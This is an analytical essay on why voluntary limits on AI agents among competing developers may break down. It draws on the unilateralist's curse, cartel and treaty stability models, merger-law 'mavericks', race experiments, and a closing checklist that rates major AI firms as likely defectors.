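The actors can share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. This is the most accurate method, but it is slow, the actors may not know who else is able to act, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share. People may also slant what they report. In the experiment in *Group size and common value public goods* (2026), each player had private information about how much a joint project would pay and could message the others before everyone chose whether to contribute. Players exaggerated more often in larger groups, but the messages improved decisions at every group size.

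They can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote or leave the choice to one member. Even a rule that the tallest member decides would remove the bias towards acting, though nobody would accept it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research, the splicing of genes from different organisms, so that they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

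The third method needs no communication. Each actor raises its own bar and goes ahead only if the step looks clearly good. The right bar depends on how many others could act. If true values and errors both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues put the best bar at 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five. The table shows what each method does for five actors whose errors are independent.

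| How the five decide | Chance of taking a step worth −1 | Chance of missing a step worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | almost 0% |
| One chosen member decides | 16% | 16% |
| Each raises its bar to 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 1% |

Deferring to national laws works less well for AI, because the unilateralist's curse then applies to countries, and the country most optimistic about a step is the most likely to allow it. The result of a vote depends on who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take the step leaves out anyone who thought it too dangerous to prepare for. A vote among frontier developers has that flaw, since a company that considered autonomous agents reckless would never have built one.

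Bostrom and colleagues also consider a historical objection. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would have stayed silent if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse happened to push them in the right direction. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further than the objection and treats acting alone as mostly beneficial. An earlier version of Bostrom and colleagues' paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also raises the worry that the principle of conformity would help powerful groups such as criminal cartels hold together.

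The objection is strongest where an error does little harm or is easy to undo. A firm that thinks a limit on agents is pointless can publish its evidence and argue for repeal without releasing an agent, so the group loses little by asking it to wait. Anthropic's finding that its testers approved most of the dangerous commands is the sort of evidence that should change the minds of firms that still rely on human approval.

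### Whether rational actors already correct for it

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the arithmetic but argues that it applies only to naive actors. Suppose that a step is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each of five developers has evidence that points the right way 75% of the time. A developer with favourable evidence affects the outcome only if the other four hold back, so it should consider only that case. If everyone follows their evidence, the other four hold back only when all their results are unfavourable. One of these cancels the developer's own favourable result, and each of the remaining three triples the odds of harm. The odds are then 27 to 1 against the release being good, a chance of less than 4%, so a rational developer would hold back.

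But if all five reason this way, nobody ever releases anything, whatever their evidence. A developer would then learn nothing from the others' silence, so it should go back to trusting its own result. In equilibrium, a developer with favourable evidence goes ahead only some of the time, which avoids this loop. With 15 developers, it would do so about 15% of the time.

For a step that is in fact harmful, the results are:

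| Number of actors | All follow their own evidence | All reason as above | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 10% |
| 15 | 99% | 43% | 2% |

So rational actors avoid the worst of the curse, because the risk no longer approaches certainty as more of them are involved. But they still take a harmful step 43% of the time, and with five actors they miss a beneficial one 14% of the time.

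The correction is also hard to apply, because each developer has to know how many others could act and how reliable their evidence is, and has to trust them to reason in the same way. A board of directors also seems unlikely to decide a release by a weighted coin toss. The post cites research in which jurors partly allowed for the effect of other people's votes, and in which firms bidding in US federal auctions were impressively rational. But bidders can learn from many auctions, while a developer may get only one chance to release the first agent of its kind.

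### What people did in experiments

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make the correction. It reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In every case the people who could force an outcome on the group had the same goal but different information.

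Participants often forced the outcome when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes held back when acting looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. Fear of blame reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

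Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation, reconstructs one of the games. A prize is in box A or box B with equal probability. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member privately receives a hint, along with the chance that it is correct, from 51% to 100%, and has to choose how reliable a hint must be before they will insist on B. Baldava fitted formulas to the data from the original experiment, which give these averages for a prize of one cent:

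| Group size | Reliability people required | Best reliability to require |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% |

People in groups of three were about as careful as they should have been, but they hardly became more careful as the group grew, when they should have become far more so. If all ten members of a group act on hints of 76%, the group opens the right box about 77% of the time, compared with 89% if they wait for hints of 90%. Members also differed a good deal in how careful they were, and the least cautious one has the most influence.

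With a prize of $1, people required about 4 points more at every group size, which made groups of three too cautious and would put groups of five close to the best level. This is mildly encouraging for a limit on the most advanced agents, because only a handful of developers could break it and they all know the stakes are high. It is discouraging for limits that thousands of deployers can break, because few of them will think about how many others are making the same choice. The game also differs from the real situation in that nobody earned more by being the one who insisted on B, whereas a developer might earn more by being the one who goes ahead.

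### Counting judgements instead of firms

The formula assumes that the firms make errors independently, but they read the same research, hire from each other and send their models to the same outside testers. If a widely used test misses a danger, they all miss it. The critic of the curse quoted above gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru, so the apparent majority reflects a single judgement.

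Suppose that part of each developer's error is common to all five and the rest is its own. With a true value of −1, the chance of a release changes as follows:

| Part of the error's variance that is common | At least one of 5 releases | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 5 |
| Half | 41% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 26% | 1.7 |
| All | 16% | 1 |

Shared beliefs make a wrong release less likely, so an assessor who treats each firm's error as independent will overstate the risk. But shared beliefs also make it less useful for firms to pool their estimates, because pooling cannot correct an error that every firm shares. Averaging the estimates cuts the risk from 58% to about 1% when the errors are independent, but only from 41% to 10% when half of the variance in the errors is shared.

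A second, independent test of the same agent is more useful than a second company's opinion of the first test. It gives the developers a chance to notice an error they all share, provided that they see the result before any of them decides whether to go ahead.

### How self-interest adds to the error

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives shared goals among the actors as the first condition for the curse. Companies that sell agents only partly meet this condition. Suppose a release is worth −1 to the world, but each developer also expects a private gain that it values at +0.5. A developer will then go ahead if it overestimates the release's value by more than 0.5, rather than by more than 1. The chance that at least one of five developers does so rises from 58% to 84% if their errors are independent, and from 41% to 65% if half the variance in their errors is shared.

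A company that stands to gain from a release has good reason to examine the evidence against it more closely than the evidence for it, so its private gain biases what it sincerely believes is a safety judgement. Few developers would notice this happening. Sharing evidence helps less when developers are biased in this way. If half the variance is common to all developers, averaging their estimates lowers the chance of a mistaken release from 65% to 26%, which is still well above the 10% for developers with no private gain.

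Distrust between rivals can be an even bigger problem. The curse model assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it, but a developer may believe that it would handle a dangerous technology more safely than its competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two actors racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. If an actor thinks it is the safer of the two, it has more reason to move first the worse it expects a catastrophe to be. The fear that would keep a developer in the agreement if it trusted the others becomes a reason to leave. The remedies also stop working, because such a developer sees a rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead, not as a sign that it has itself misjudged the danger.

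## Calculating whether staying in the agreement pays

A firm can judge the risk correctly and still drop a limit on its AI agents because doing so is profitable. Economists have studied this temptation most closely in cartels, groups of competing firms that agree to keep prices high. Cartels harm customers, whereas limits on AI agents should protect people, but in both kinds of agreement, each member gives up a quick gain and counts on the others to do the same.

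### How patient the firms have to be

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, begin with n firms that sell an identical product at the same cost. While they all keep the price high, they earn a joint profit of π a month and each gets π/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the rest wins every customer and earns all of π for one month. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

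A firm with a monthly discount factor of δ values staying at (π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals (π/n)/(1 − δ). It values cheating at π. Staying pays if

(π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the minimum weight that firms must give to future profits for cooperation to be worth more than the one-time gain from defecting. It is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. It rises with n because each firm in a larger group has a smaller share to protect and more customers to take from the others.

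If the others take k months to react, the cheat earns π in each of those months, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n. The table gives the discount factor firms need.

| Number of firms | Others react after 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

For five firms, a three-month delay harms an agreement more than doubling their number. Buyers can exploit this. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government bought vaccines in bulk, which made each contract more valuable and delayed the next chance to retaliate. Large annual contracts for AI agents could weaken a shared limit in the same way.

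A company that pays 10% a year for its capital has a monthly discount factor of about 0.992, slightly higher than the largest figure in the table. On these assumptions, healthy firms are therefore patient enough to keep almost any agreement, so an assessor should look for reasons a firm might value the future less than interest rates suggest.

Innovation makes cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose a breakthrough that overturns the market has probability ρ each month and is as likely to favour a loyal firm as a cheat. Firms then act as if their discount factor were δ(1 − ρ). Five healthy firms that need three months to react would stop cooperating if ρ were above about 6% a month. Growth has the opposite effect because it makes later profits larger, but it also attracts new firms. If members expect newcomers to take their profits anyway, they have less to lose by cheating.

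Most limits on agents would not give a defector the whole market. The calculation then needs three figures: a firm's monthly profit while everyone keeps the limit (C), while it alone has dropped it (D), and after the others have followed (P). Staying pays if

δ^k ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

For the five coding-agent firms, C is $20 million, D is $30 million and P is $10 million. The critical discount factor is 0.5 if the others follow after a month and 0.79 if they take three months. The factor is lower than for a five-firm cartel because Elm takes only part of its rivals' business.

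Firms patient enough to gain from cooperating can still fail to cooperate, because everyone dropping the rule is also an equilibrium. How far their patience exceeds the minimum seems to matter too, although in the standard theory it only matters whether they meet it. Bruttel ran an experiment with pairs of price-setting sellers and found that they were less likely to cooperate when this minimum, the critical discount factor, was higher. An assessor should therefore put little trust in a limit that is only slightly better for firms to keep than to break.

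### Why agreements stay small

The calculation so far assumes that every firm starts inside the agreement and that one departure ends it. Often the others stay in, and the firm that left benefits from their restraint.

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms form a cartel, set the price and cut their output to keep it high. The remaining firms sell as much as they like at that price, so an outsider always earns more than a member.

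A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. A firm that leaves has to sell at a lower price, because one fewer firm is restricting output. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one cartel size that is stable in both ways.

In their example, demand is n(1 − p) at price p, and it costs a firm q²/2 to produce a quantity q. With five firms, and with profits scaled so that each firm earns $12.5 million without a cartel, the example gives these results in millions of dollars:

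| Members of the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.5 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 14.9 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 16.7 | – |

Three firms is the only stable cartel size. A member that left would earn 13.6 instead of 13.7, and an outsider that joined would earn 14.9 instead of 15.1. In a cartel of all five, each firm would earn 16.7, but any of them could earn 17.7 by leaving.

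The stable cartel still has three firms in a larger industry, so its effect on price shrinks. It raises the price by about 10% in an industry of five firms and by about 0.6% in an industry of twenty.

Treaties have the same problem, since no court can force a country to join one or stay in it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. A treaty can attract many members only when full cooperation would bring little benefit.

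Suppose there are twenty AI developers. Holding back costs a developer $10 million a month, and each developer's restraint is worth $4 million a month to every one of the twenty. Members of the agreement hold back only if it pays them as a group, which takes at least three of them, since three times 4 is more than 10. If one of three members leaves, the other two stop holding back, so leaving costs it money. If one of four leaves, the other three carry on, and the leaver saves $10 million and loses only $4 million. The agreement therefore ends up with three members, although each of the twenty developers would be $70 million a month better off if everyone held back than if no one did.

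Now suppose that each developer's restraint is worth only $1.1 million to every developer, including itself. Holding back pays the group only if it has at least ten members, so the agreement grows to ten. But full cooperation would now be worth only $12 million a month to each developer.

Repeated play might sustain a larger agreement by letting members punish a country that leaves. Barrett modelled this, allowing only punishments that members would not rather call off, and reached the same pessimistic conclusion. The coding-agent firms show why that condition matters. After Elm defects and the others follow, all five earn $10 million a month and would gain by restoring the rule. If Elm expects the others to forgive it after one month, it gains $10 million, loses $10 million the next month, and comes out slightly ahead because the gain comes first.

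### What experiments and real cartels show

Economists have long looked for the number of firms at which cooperation breaks down. Selten (1973), in *A simple model of imperfect competition*, treated joining a cartel as a move in the game and concluded that cooperation tends to hold with four firms and break down with six. Staying outside the cartel becomes more attractive as the number of competitors grows.

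In experiments, collusion breaks down in even smaller groups. In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001), participants played firms that each chose how much to produce. Some pairs colluded, groups of three produced about as much as firms that each act in their own interest, and groups of four or five never colluded. More time does not seem to help groups of four collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let groups play for 1,200 rounds. Pairs slowly became more collusive, but no group of four did so permanently.

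Many of these players could not talk to each other. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several similar experiments, including one in which groups without communication colluded more as group size fell from six players to four and then to two. Firms negotiating a limit on AI agents would talk to each other, as real cartels do.

Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had caught since 1990 in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*. Members of every cartel met face to face. The cartels had 7.4 members on average, and the largest had 35. Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members had no detectable effect on how soon a cartel broke up, even when they tested for a threshold like Selten's.

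Having many members may still weaken an agreement, because the study includes only cartels that formed, and large groups may fail before then. Many of the larger cartels also had a trade association to organise them. A reasonable reading is that having many members makes an agreement hard to start and that organisation determines whether it lasts.

Cartels last longer than the simple theory might suggest. An earlier survey, *What Determines Cartel Success* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), put their average life at about five years across a range of studies, though many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. In the later sample of 81, the average was 8.1 years and the median was seven. That sample probably overstates the typical life, because the authorities may never notice a cartel that collapses within months. Even so, a twelve-month limit on AI agents is short by comparison.

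Only six of the 81 cartels broke up mainly because of cheating. Antitrust enforcement ended almost 80% of them, sometimes after a member had confessed in return for leniency. Many others survived cheating for years, so an assessor should not treat one small breach of a limit on AI agents as proof that the limit has failed. In the 2006 survey, the most common causes of failure were new competitors and disputes over how to adapt the agreement when conditions changed.

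New competitors can take market share quickly. Producers of vitamin B6 ran a cartel in the early 1990s, but Chinese firms outside it increased their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. The members abandoned the cartel in 1994. Developers that agree to slow down could similarly lose customers to open-weight models from outside the agreement, even if every member keeps its word.

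Levenstein and Suslow found that a cartel was much more likely to collapse if one of its members earned too little to pay the interest on its debts, while changes in market interest rates had no effect. The calculation implies this if healthy firms' discount factors are far enough above the critical value that a change in rates doesn't matter, while desperate firms' discount factors fall below it. Punishment did less good than theory would suggest. Cartels that punished cheats were more likely to break up on their own, and cartels with an agreed way to compensate members for lost sales were less likely to. Punishment may be a symptom, since cartels that resorted to it often had deeper disagreements about how to share the market.

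### When a defector's lead lasts

A developer that drops a limit on AI agents may gain a lead that its rivals cannot take away, whereas a firm that cuts its price can expect its rivals to match the cut.

Ivaldi and fellow economists note that a firm that breaks an agreement by building a large, long-lived factory presents its rivals with a fait accompli. They consider collusion on research very unlikely, because research is slow, uncertain and hard for outsiders to see. An agreement to slow down AI training resembles a cartel on research more than one on prices. A rule that agents need approval is closer to a price, since a firm can change either in a day.

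Suppose Elm believes going first gives it some chance of a permanent lead worth $50 million a month. If it doesn't get that lead, it earns $10 million a month once the others have followed.

| Chance of a permanent lead | Elm's expected monthly profit after the others follow | Discount factor needed for staying to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | 0.50 |
| 10% | $14 million | 0.63 |
| 20% | $18 million | 0.83 |
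| 25% | $20 million | 1.00 |
| Above 25% | Over $20 million | None is high enough |

When the chance of a permanent lead is above 25%, more patient developers are more tempted to defect. At 40%, defecting is worth about $13 million in today's money if Elm's discount factor is 0.3, and $64 million if it is 0.9. A rich developer that plans decades ahead, normally the safest partner, is therefore the most dangerous one here.

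So far, rivals have closed leads in AI within months. A lead that rivals can close in six months has the same effect as a six-month delay in their reaction. It would raise the critical discount factor for the coding-agent firms to 0.89, still well below 0.992. The rivals may also overtake the defector, as rivals can when factories wear out quickly.

If a company's agents help to build better agents, its lead could grow by itself, from three months to six, for example. This risk is a reason to take seriously Amodei's proposal that developers wait before using each new frontier model in their own research. An assessor who thinks AI research has reached that point should not count on the threat of retaliation to keep companies within a limit.

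### When nobody can see the breach

Rivals may never notice a company that lets agents run unsupervised inside its own research department.

Suppose rivals have a chance d of discovering a breach each month, and break the agreement themselves as soon as they discover it. For the coding-agent firms, the critical discount factor becomes 1/(1 + d). It is 0.5 if discovery within a month is certain, 0.91 if the chance is 10% a month and 0.99 if the chance is 1%. A healthy firm will stay if the chance is above about 0.8% a month. If the market also has a 5% monthly chance of being overturned, the chance of discovery must be about 6% a month for the firm to stay.

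Poor visibility also causes false alarms. When a competitor's model suddenly improves, the others can't tell whether it broke the limit or had a good idea. Ivaldi and colleagues describe the same problem for firms that lose sales and don't know whether a rival has undercut them or customers have stopped buying. Cheating is safe if firms ignore every such loss, but if they always retaliate, they sometimes punish an innocent firm.

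If there is a 5% chance of a false alarm each month and retaliation permanently ends the agreement, it lasts 20 months on average even if nobody cheats. Firms can instead retaliate for a limited time and then return to the agreement, but the retaliation has to last long enough to deter cheating. Outside inspectors could reduce both false alarms and undetected cheating.

### When outsiders get the benefit

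Cartel members collect much of the extra profit from high prices, whereas much of the benefit from careful AI agents goes to the public rather than to the members of the agreement.

Suppose that people outside the industry bear part of the $10 million a month that each defector's accidents cost in the coding-agent market.

| Share of accident costs that the five firms bear | Profit of the first defector | Profit after all have followed | Discount factor needed |
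|---|---|---|---|
| All | $30 million | $10 million | 0.50 |
| Half | $31 million | $15 million | 0.69 |
| A tenth | $31.8 million | $19 million | 0.92 |
| None | $32 million | $20 million | 1.00 |

If the firms bear none of the cost, Elm has nothing to fear from retaliation. Once the others follow, it earns the same $20 million as before, and it keeps the extra profit from the month it defected alone. All five firms would be just as well off without the rule, so none has a selfish reason to keep it, however much harm it prevents. Liability for accidents gives them a selfish reason. It also helps if managers care about harm to the public, since they may act as if their firm bore some of the cost, but an assessor should look for cases where they have lost money to prevent harm.

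Competitors outside the agreement benefit too. If they take customers from firms that hold back, C falls every month. When C drops from $20 million to $15 million, the critical discount factor for the coding-agent firms rises from 0.5 to 0.75. At $10 million, staying cannot pay, because members earn no more than they would if everyone had dropped the rule.

A limit that would survive each of these problems alone can fail when they occur together. Suppose Elm's rivals take three months to notice a breach, the firms bear half the cost of accidents, and going first has a 10% chance of bringing a permanent lead worth $50 million a month. For staying to pay, the discount factor must be at least 0.79, 0.69 and 0.63 under these conditions taken separately, and 0.96 under all three together. A healthy firm in a market with a 5% monthly chance of being overturned has an effective discount factor of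 0.942, so it would stay under any one of the conditions but leave under all three. If its rivals could notice a breach after two months instead of three, the combined requirement would fall to 0.938, and staying would barely pay.

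## Identifying the firm most likely to break ranks

Firms that sell the same kind of agent in the same market can need very different amounts of persuading to keep a limit. If one departure would break the limit, the firm with the least reason to keep it matters more than the average firm. Antitrust officials have looked for that firm for decades, usually to protect it.

### The maverick in merger law

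A maverick is a firm whose incentives make it unusually likely to break ranks with its industry. Firms that want to keep prices high without a full agreement can raise them only as far as their most reluctant competitor will follow, because that competitor will take their customers if they go further. *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion* (Baker, 2002) proposed rebuilding the part of merger law that deals with this coordination around the maverick. As *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review* (Kolasky, 2002) explains the idea, a merger that removes the maverick makes it easier for the remaining firms to coordinate, unless another firm can take over the role. A merger that removes some other firm probably changes little.

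The least strict firm also determines how strict a shared limit on agents can be. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar would require a person's approval for any payment above $100, Dogwood for any above $1,000, and Elm only for those above $50,000. If the rule fails when one firm stays out, the strictest rule the five can keep requires approval above $50,000. A merger of Ash and Birch would not change this. If Cedar bought Elm and applied its own threshold there, the strictest workable threshold would drop to $1,000.

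US merger guidelines have warned about the loss of mavericks since 1992. *Guideline 3* of the U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 version defines a maverick as "a firm with a disruptive presence in a market" and adds that a firm with a small share may have less reason to coordinate because it has more to gain from winning new business.

The idea featured heavily in a case about tax software. In 2010 Intuit, which makes TurboTax, had 62% of the US market for do-it-yourself tax programs, H&R Block had 16% and TaxACT had 13%. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2011), TaxACT offered free federal filing to every taxpayer in 2004, through a joint scheme between the software companies and the tax authority. Intuit matched the offer and nearly everyone else followed. The companies then lobbied the government to restrict free filing, and the authority did so in October 2005.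 Two months later TaxACT offered it to everyone on its own website, and Intuit and H&R Block again ended up with free products. So a firm with about an eighth of the market had set the price of a basic federal return for all three.

H&R Block agreed in 2010 to buy TaxACT for $287.5 million. Its internal documents said the purchase would help it "regain control of industry pricing and avoid further price erosion". The Justice Department sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2011) found the purchase unlawful. The ruling rested partly on the argument that TaxACT was a maverick, but Proskauer's *H&R Blocked* (2011) notes that the court also saw a danger in what the merged company could do by itself. The judge, Beryl Howell, found the dispute over the word "maverick" unhelpful and asked instead whether TaxACT consistently held prices down, which is also the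 better question for an assessor.

### How the most reckless firm sets the level for all

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, an economic model from Vanderbilt University, reaches a stark version of this conclusion. Each of N firms chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, a number x. If any firm's x exceeds a level that nobody knows in advance, a catastrophe costs every firm 1. Otherwise the firms compete for a prize, and firm i wins it with probability

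xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α)

When α is high, a small advantage nearly decides the contest. Firm i values the prize at πᵢ, so a firm with π = 0.05 cares twenty times as much about avoiding the catastrophe as about winning.

Only the loosest firm affects the chance of a catastrophe. A firm stricter than the loosest can therefore relax its limits and improve its chance of winning without adding danger. It keeps doing so until it has caught up, so in every equilibrium where firms don't randomize, they all end at the same x, however much their preferences differ. The firm with the highest π determines where that level can settle, because it has the most to gain by going further.

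Suppose there are five firms, α is 1, and the risk of a catastrophe rises in proportion to x. Polborn's formula gives a risk of 0.8% in the safest equilibrium if every firm has π = 0.05. If one of the five has π = 0.5 instead, the risk is 6.8%, the same as if all five were that eager.

The result depends on loosening limits being free. Polborn points out that if it has a direct cost, firms that value the prize much less may stay stricter. To see how much this helps, suppose that loosening limits enough to add one percentage point of risk also costs a firm, in insurance and clean-up for instance, 0.3% of what a catastrophe would cost it.

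| Five firms | Risk if a cautious firm were the loosest | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| All cautious, loosening is free | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Four cautious and one eager, loosening is free | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Four cautious and one eager, loosening has a cost | 1.6% | 7.3% |

With the cost included, the four cautious firms no longer copy the eager one. Nobody is safer, though, because the eager firm still determines the risk. Its chance of winning the prize is now 54%.

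The result also assumes that harm depends only on the loosest firm. If each firm's accidents added to the total, a cautious firm would reduce the harm by staying strict and might accept a smaller chance of winning. Identical limits across an industry are therefore poor evidence of identical views, at least where everyone fears a single catastrophe, because four of the five firms may simply be matching the loosest one.

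Polborn also finds that the risk is highest with two competitors, provided that no firm values the prize above its own survival. With more rivals, taking slightly more risk is less likely to win a firm the prize. If every firm has π = 0.5, the risk is 9.1% with two firms, 6.8% with five and 4.1% with ten. But the firms in this model choose only once and cannot punish one another, so the model describes the pressure on an agreement better than the agreement itself.

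### Whether anyone can spot a maverick beforehand

It is easy to call a firm a maverick once it has broken ranks. Truth on the Market's *Merger Lore* mocks the label as a reason regulators can always find to block the purchase of a small firm. Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel (2020) take the idea more seriously in *Endogenous Maverick Behavior* but share part of the worry. They observe that every industry has a firm with the lowest costs, and that many of those firms never disrupt anything.

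Baker's three tests can help officials identify the firm most likely to break ranks. Officials can look at past conduct, such as which firm started price cuts or refused to follow price rises. They can check whether market prices respond to changes in one firm's costs but not another's. They can also look for traits that make cooperation unattractive, such as spare capacity. The first two tests need events, but small, earlier ones are enough. Officials also apply the "maverick" label selectively. Kwoka and colleagues cite a count in which it came up in only 22 of 274 European merger investigations since 2000.

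Six signs are visible before a firm leaves a limit on AI agents:

| Sign | Why leaving becomes attractive | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Small share | Few customers to lose and many to win | Usage figures for the market in question |
| Spare capacity | The firm can serve customers who switch | Computing power, closed sign-ups, open weights |
| Low costs | It still earns money at prices that hurt rivals | Price per token |
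| A different source of revenue | A damaged agent market costs it little | Company accounts |
| Investors who reward risk | A small chance of leading is worth more to them than a safe fourth place | Funding rounds, cash left, who controls the votes |
| Little to lose from an accident | Others pay for the harm | Liability, insurance, who runs the model |

These signs go out of date as a firm's market share and cost advantage change. Kwoka and colleagues model a small firm with no production costs that faces one large rival, whose costs are a fifth of the highest price any customer would pay. The small firm does best by selling everything it can make until it has about 40% of sales. After that, it earns more by helping its rival keep the price up. If it faces two large rivals that compete with each other, it makes this switch at about 14%. A shrinking cost advantage has the same effect.

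Southwest Airlines seems to have followed this path. Its costs per seat-mile were roughly 30% below those of the older US airlines in the early 2000s but only 7% below by 2014. Between 2007 and 2012, Southwest cut nearly 10% of its domestic departures, as its larger competitors did. A small AI developer that would break a limit today might likewise defend it once it has customers to lose.

### Whether falling behind makes people reckless

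A losing firm has another reason to drop a limit, since it may have no other way to catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with 338 people recruited online, who played rival companies in pairs.

In each round, a player who chose Safe moved one step forward and a player who chose Unsafe moved one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. However, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

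Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis, if the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 27% in one analysis and 34% in another. Only the larger estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only narrowly (p = 0.048, against p = 0.113 for the smaller one). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns while exploring the data, after their preregistered predictions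 had failed.

The rules of the game still give a reason to expect the effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. A company that expects to be out of the market in a year is in much the same position. The players' taste for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their choices in the race. An assessor should probably focus less on a chief executive's personality and more on how far behind the company is and what its rivals did last month.

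### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how a newcomer can disrupt an industry's habits. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. Anyone could download the weights, and DeepSeek's own service charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

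Rivals responded on price, release timing and openness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring some releases forward. On January 31, OpenAI launched a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $4.40 per million output tokens and made it available to free ChatGPT users. Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and in August the company published its first open-weight language models since 2019. In China, Baidu had long defended closed models, but it made its chatbot free in March and published the weights of its Ernie models in June.

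DeepSeek did not cause all of this. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, so some version of it was coming anyway. The free access and the turn towards open weights are better evidence of pressure. DeepSeek broke a commercial habit rather than a safety limit, but a limit on agents would face the same pressure from customers.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) reports more than 930,000 downloads of the Kimi app in the week after the release, three times as many as the week before. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, switched to Kimi for many daily tasks within days. Demand soon brought Moonshot so close to its capacity limits that it temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions.

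Some of the strongest early reactions to K3 came from the US government, which accused Moonshot of drawing on Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also warned that more sanctions could follow. Among competitors, Alibaba previewed a new Qwen model the same month, and an analyst quoted by AsiaOne said US companies were looking for ways to offer cheaper models. None of this shows a US developer loosening a limit because of K3.

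Cloud companies can also run open-weight models, so an assessor should count an open-weight developer as having spare capacity even when its own service is full, as Moonshot's was.

The evidence available in December 2024 would have put DeepSeek on a shortlist of firms likely to break ranks, rather than singled it out. The best clue was its past conduct. In May 2024 it had released a model so cheap that ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all cut their prices within weeks. It had also published the weights of its models, and its parent company had money from another business. But several other Chinese startups were also small and cheap, and most of them never challenged OpenAI.

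### The checklist in December 2026

The table applies the six signs, plus past conduct, to the developers that matter most for a limit on companies' agents. Several entries are judgements, some of which a more careful assessor might change.

| Sign | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google | Meta | Moonshot | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small share of large companies' agents | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
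| Spare capacity | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Yes, through cloud companies | Yes, through cloud companies |
| Low prices | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Different source of revenue | No | Yes, advertising | Yes, advertising | No | Yes, a hedge fund |
| Investors who reward risk | Yes | No | Partly, since the founder controls the votes | Yes | Unclear |
| Little to lose from an accident | No | No | Partly | Probably | Probably |
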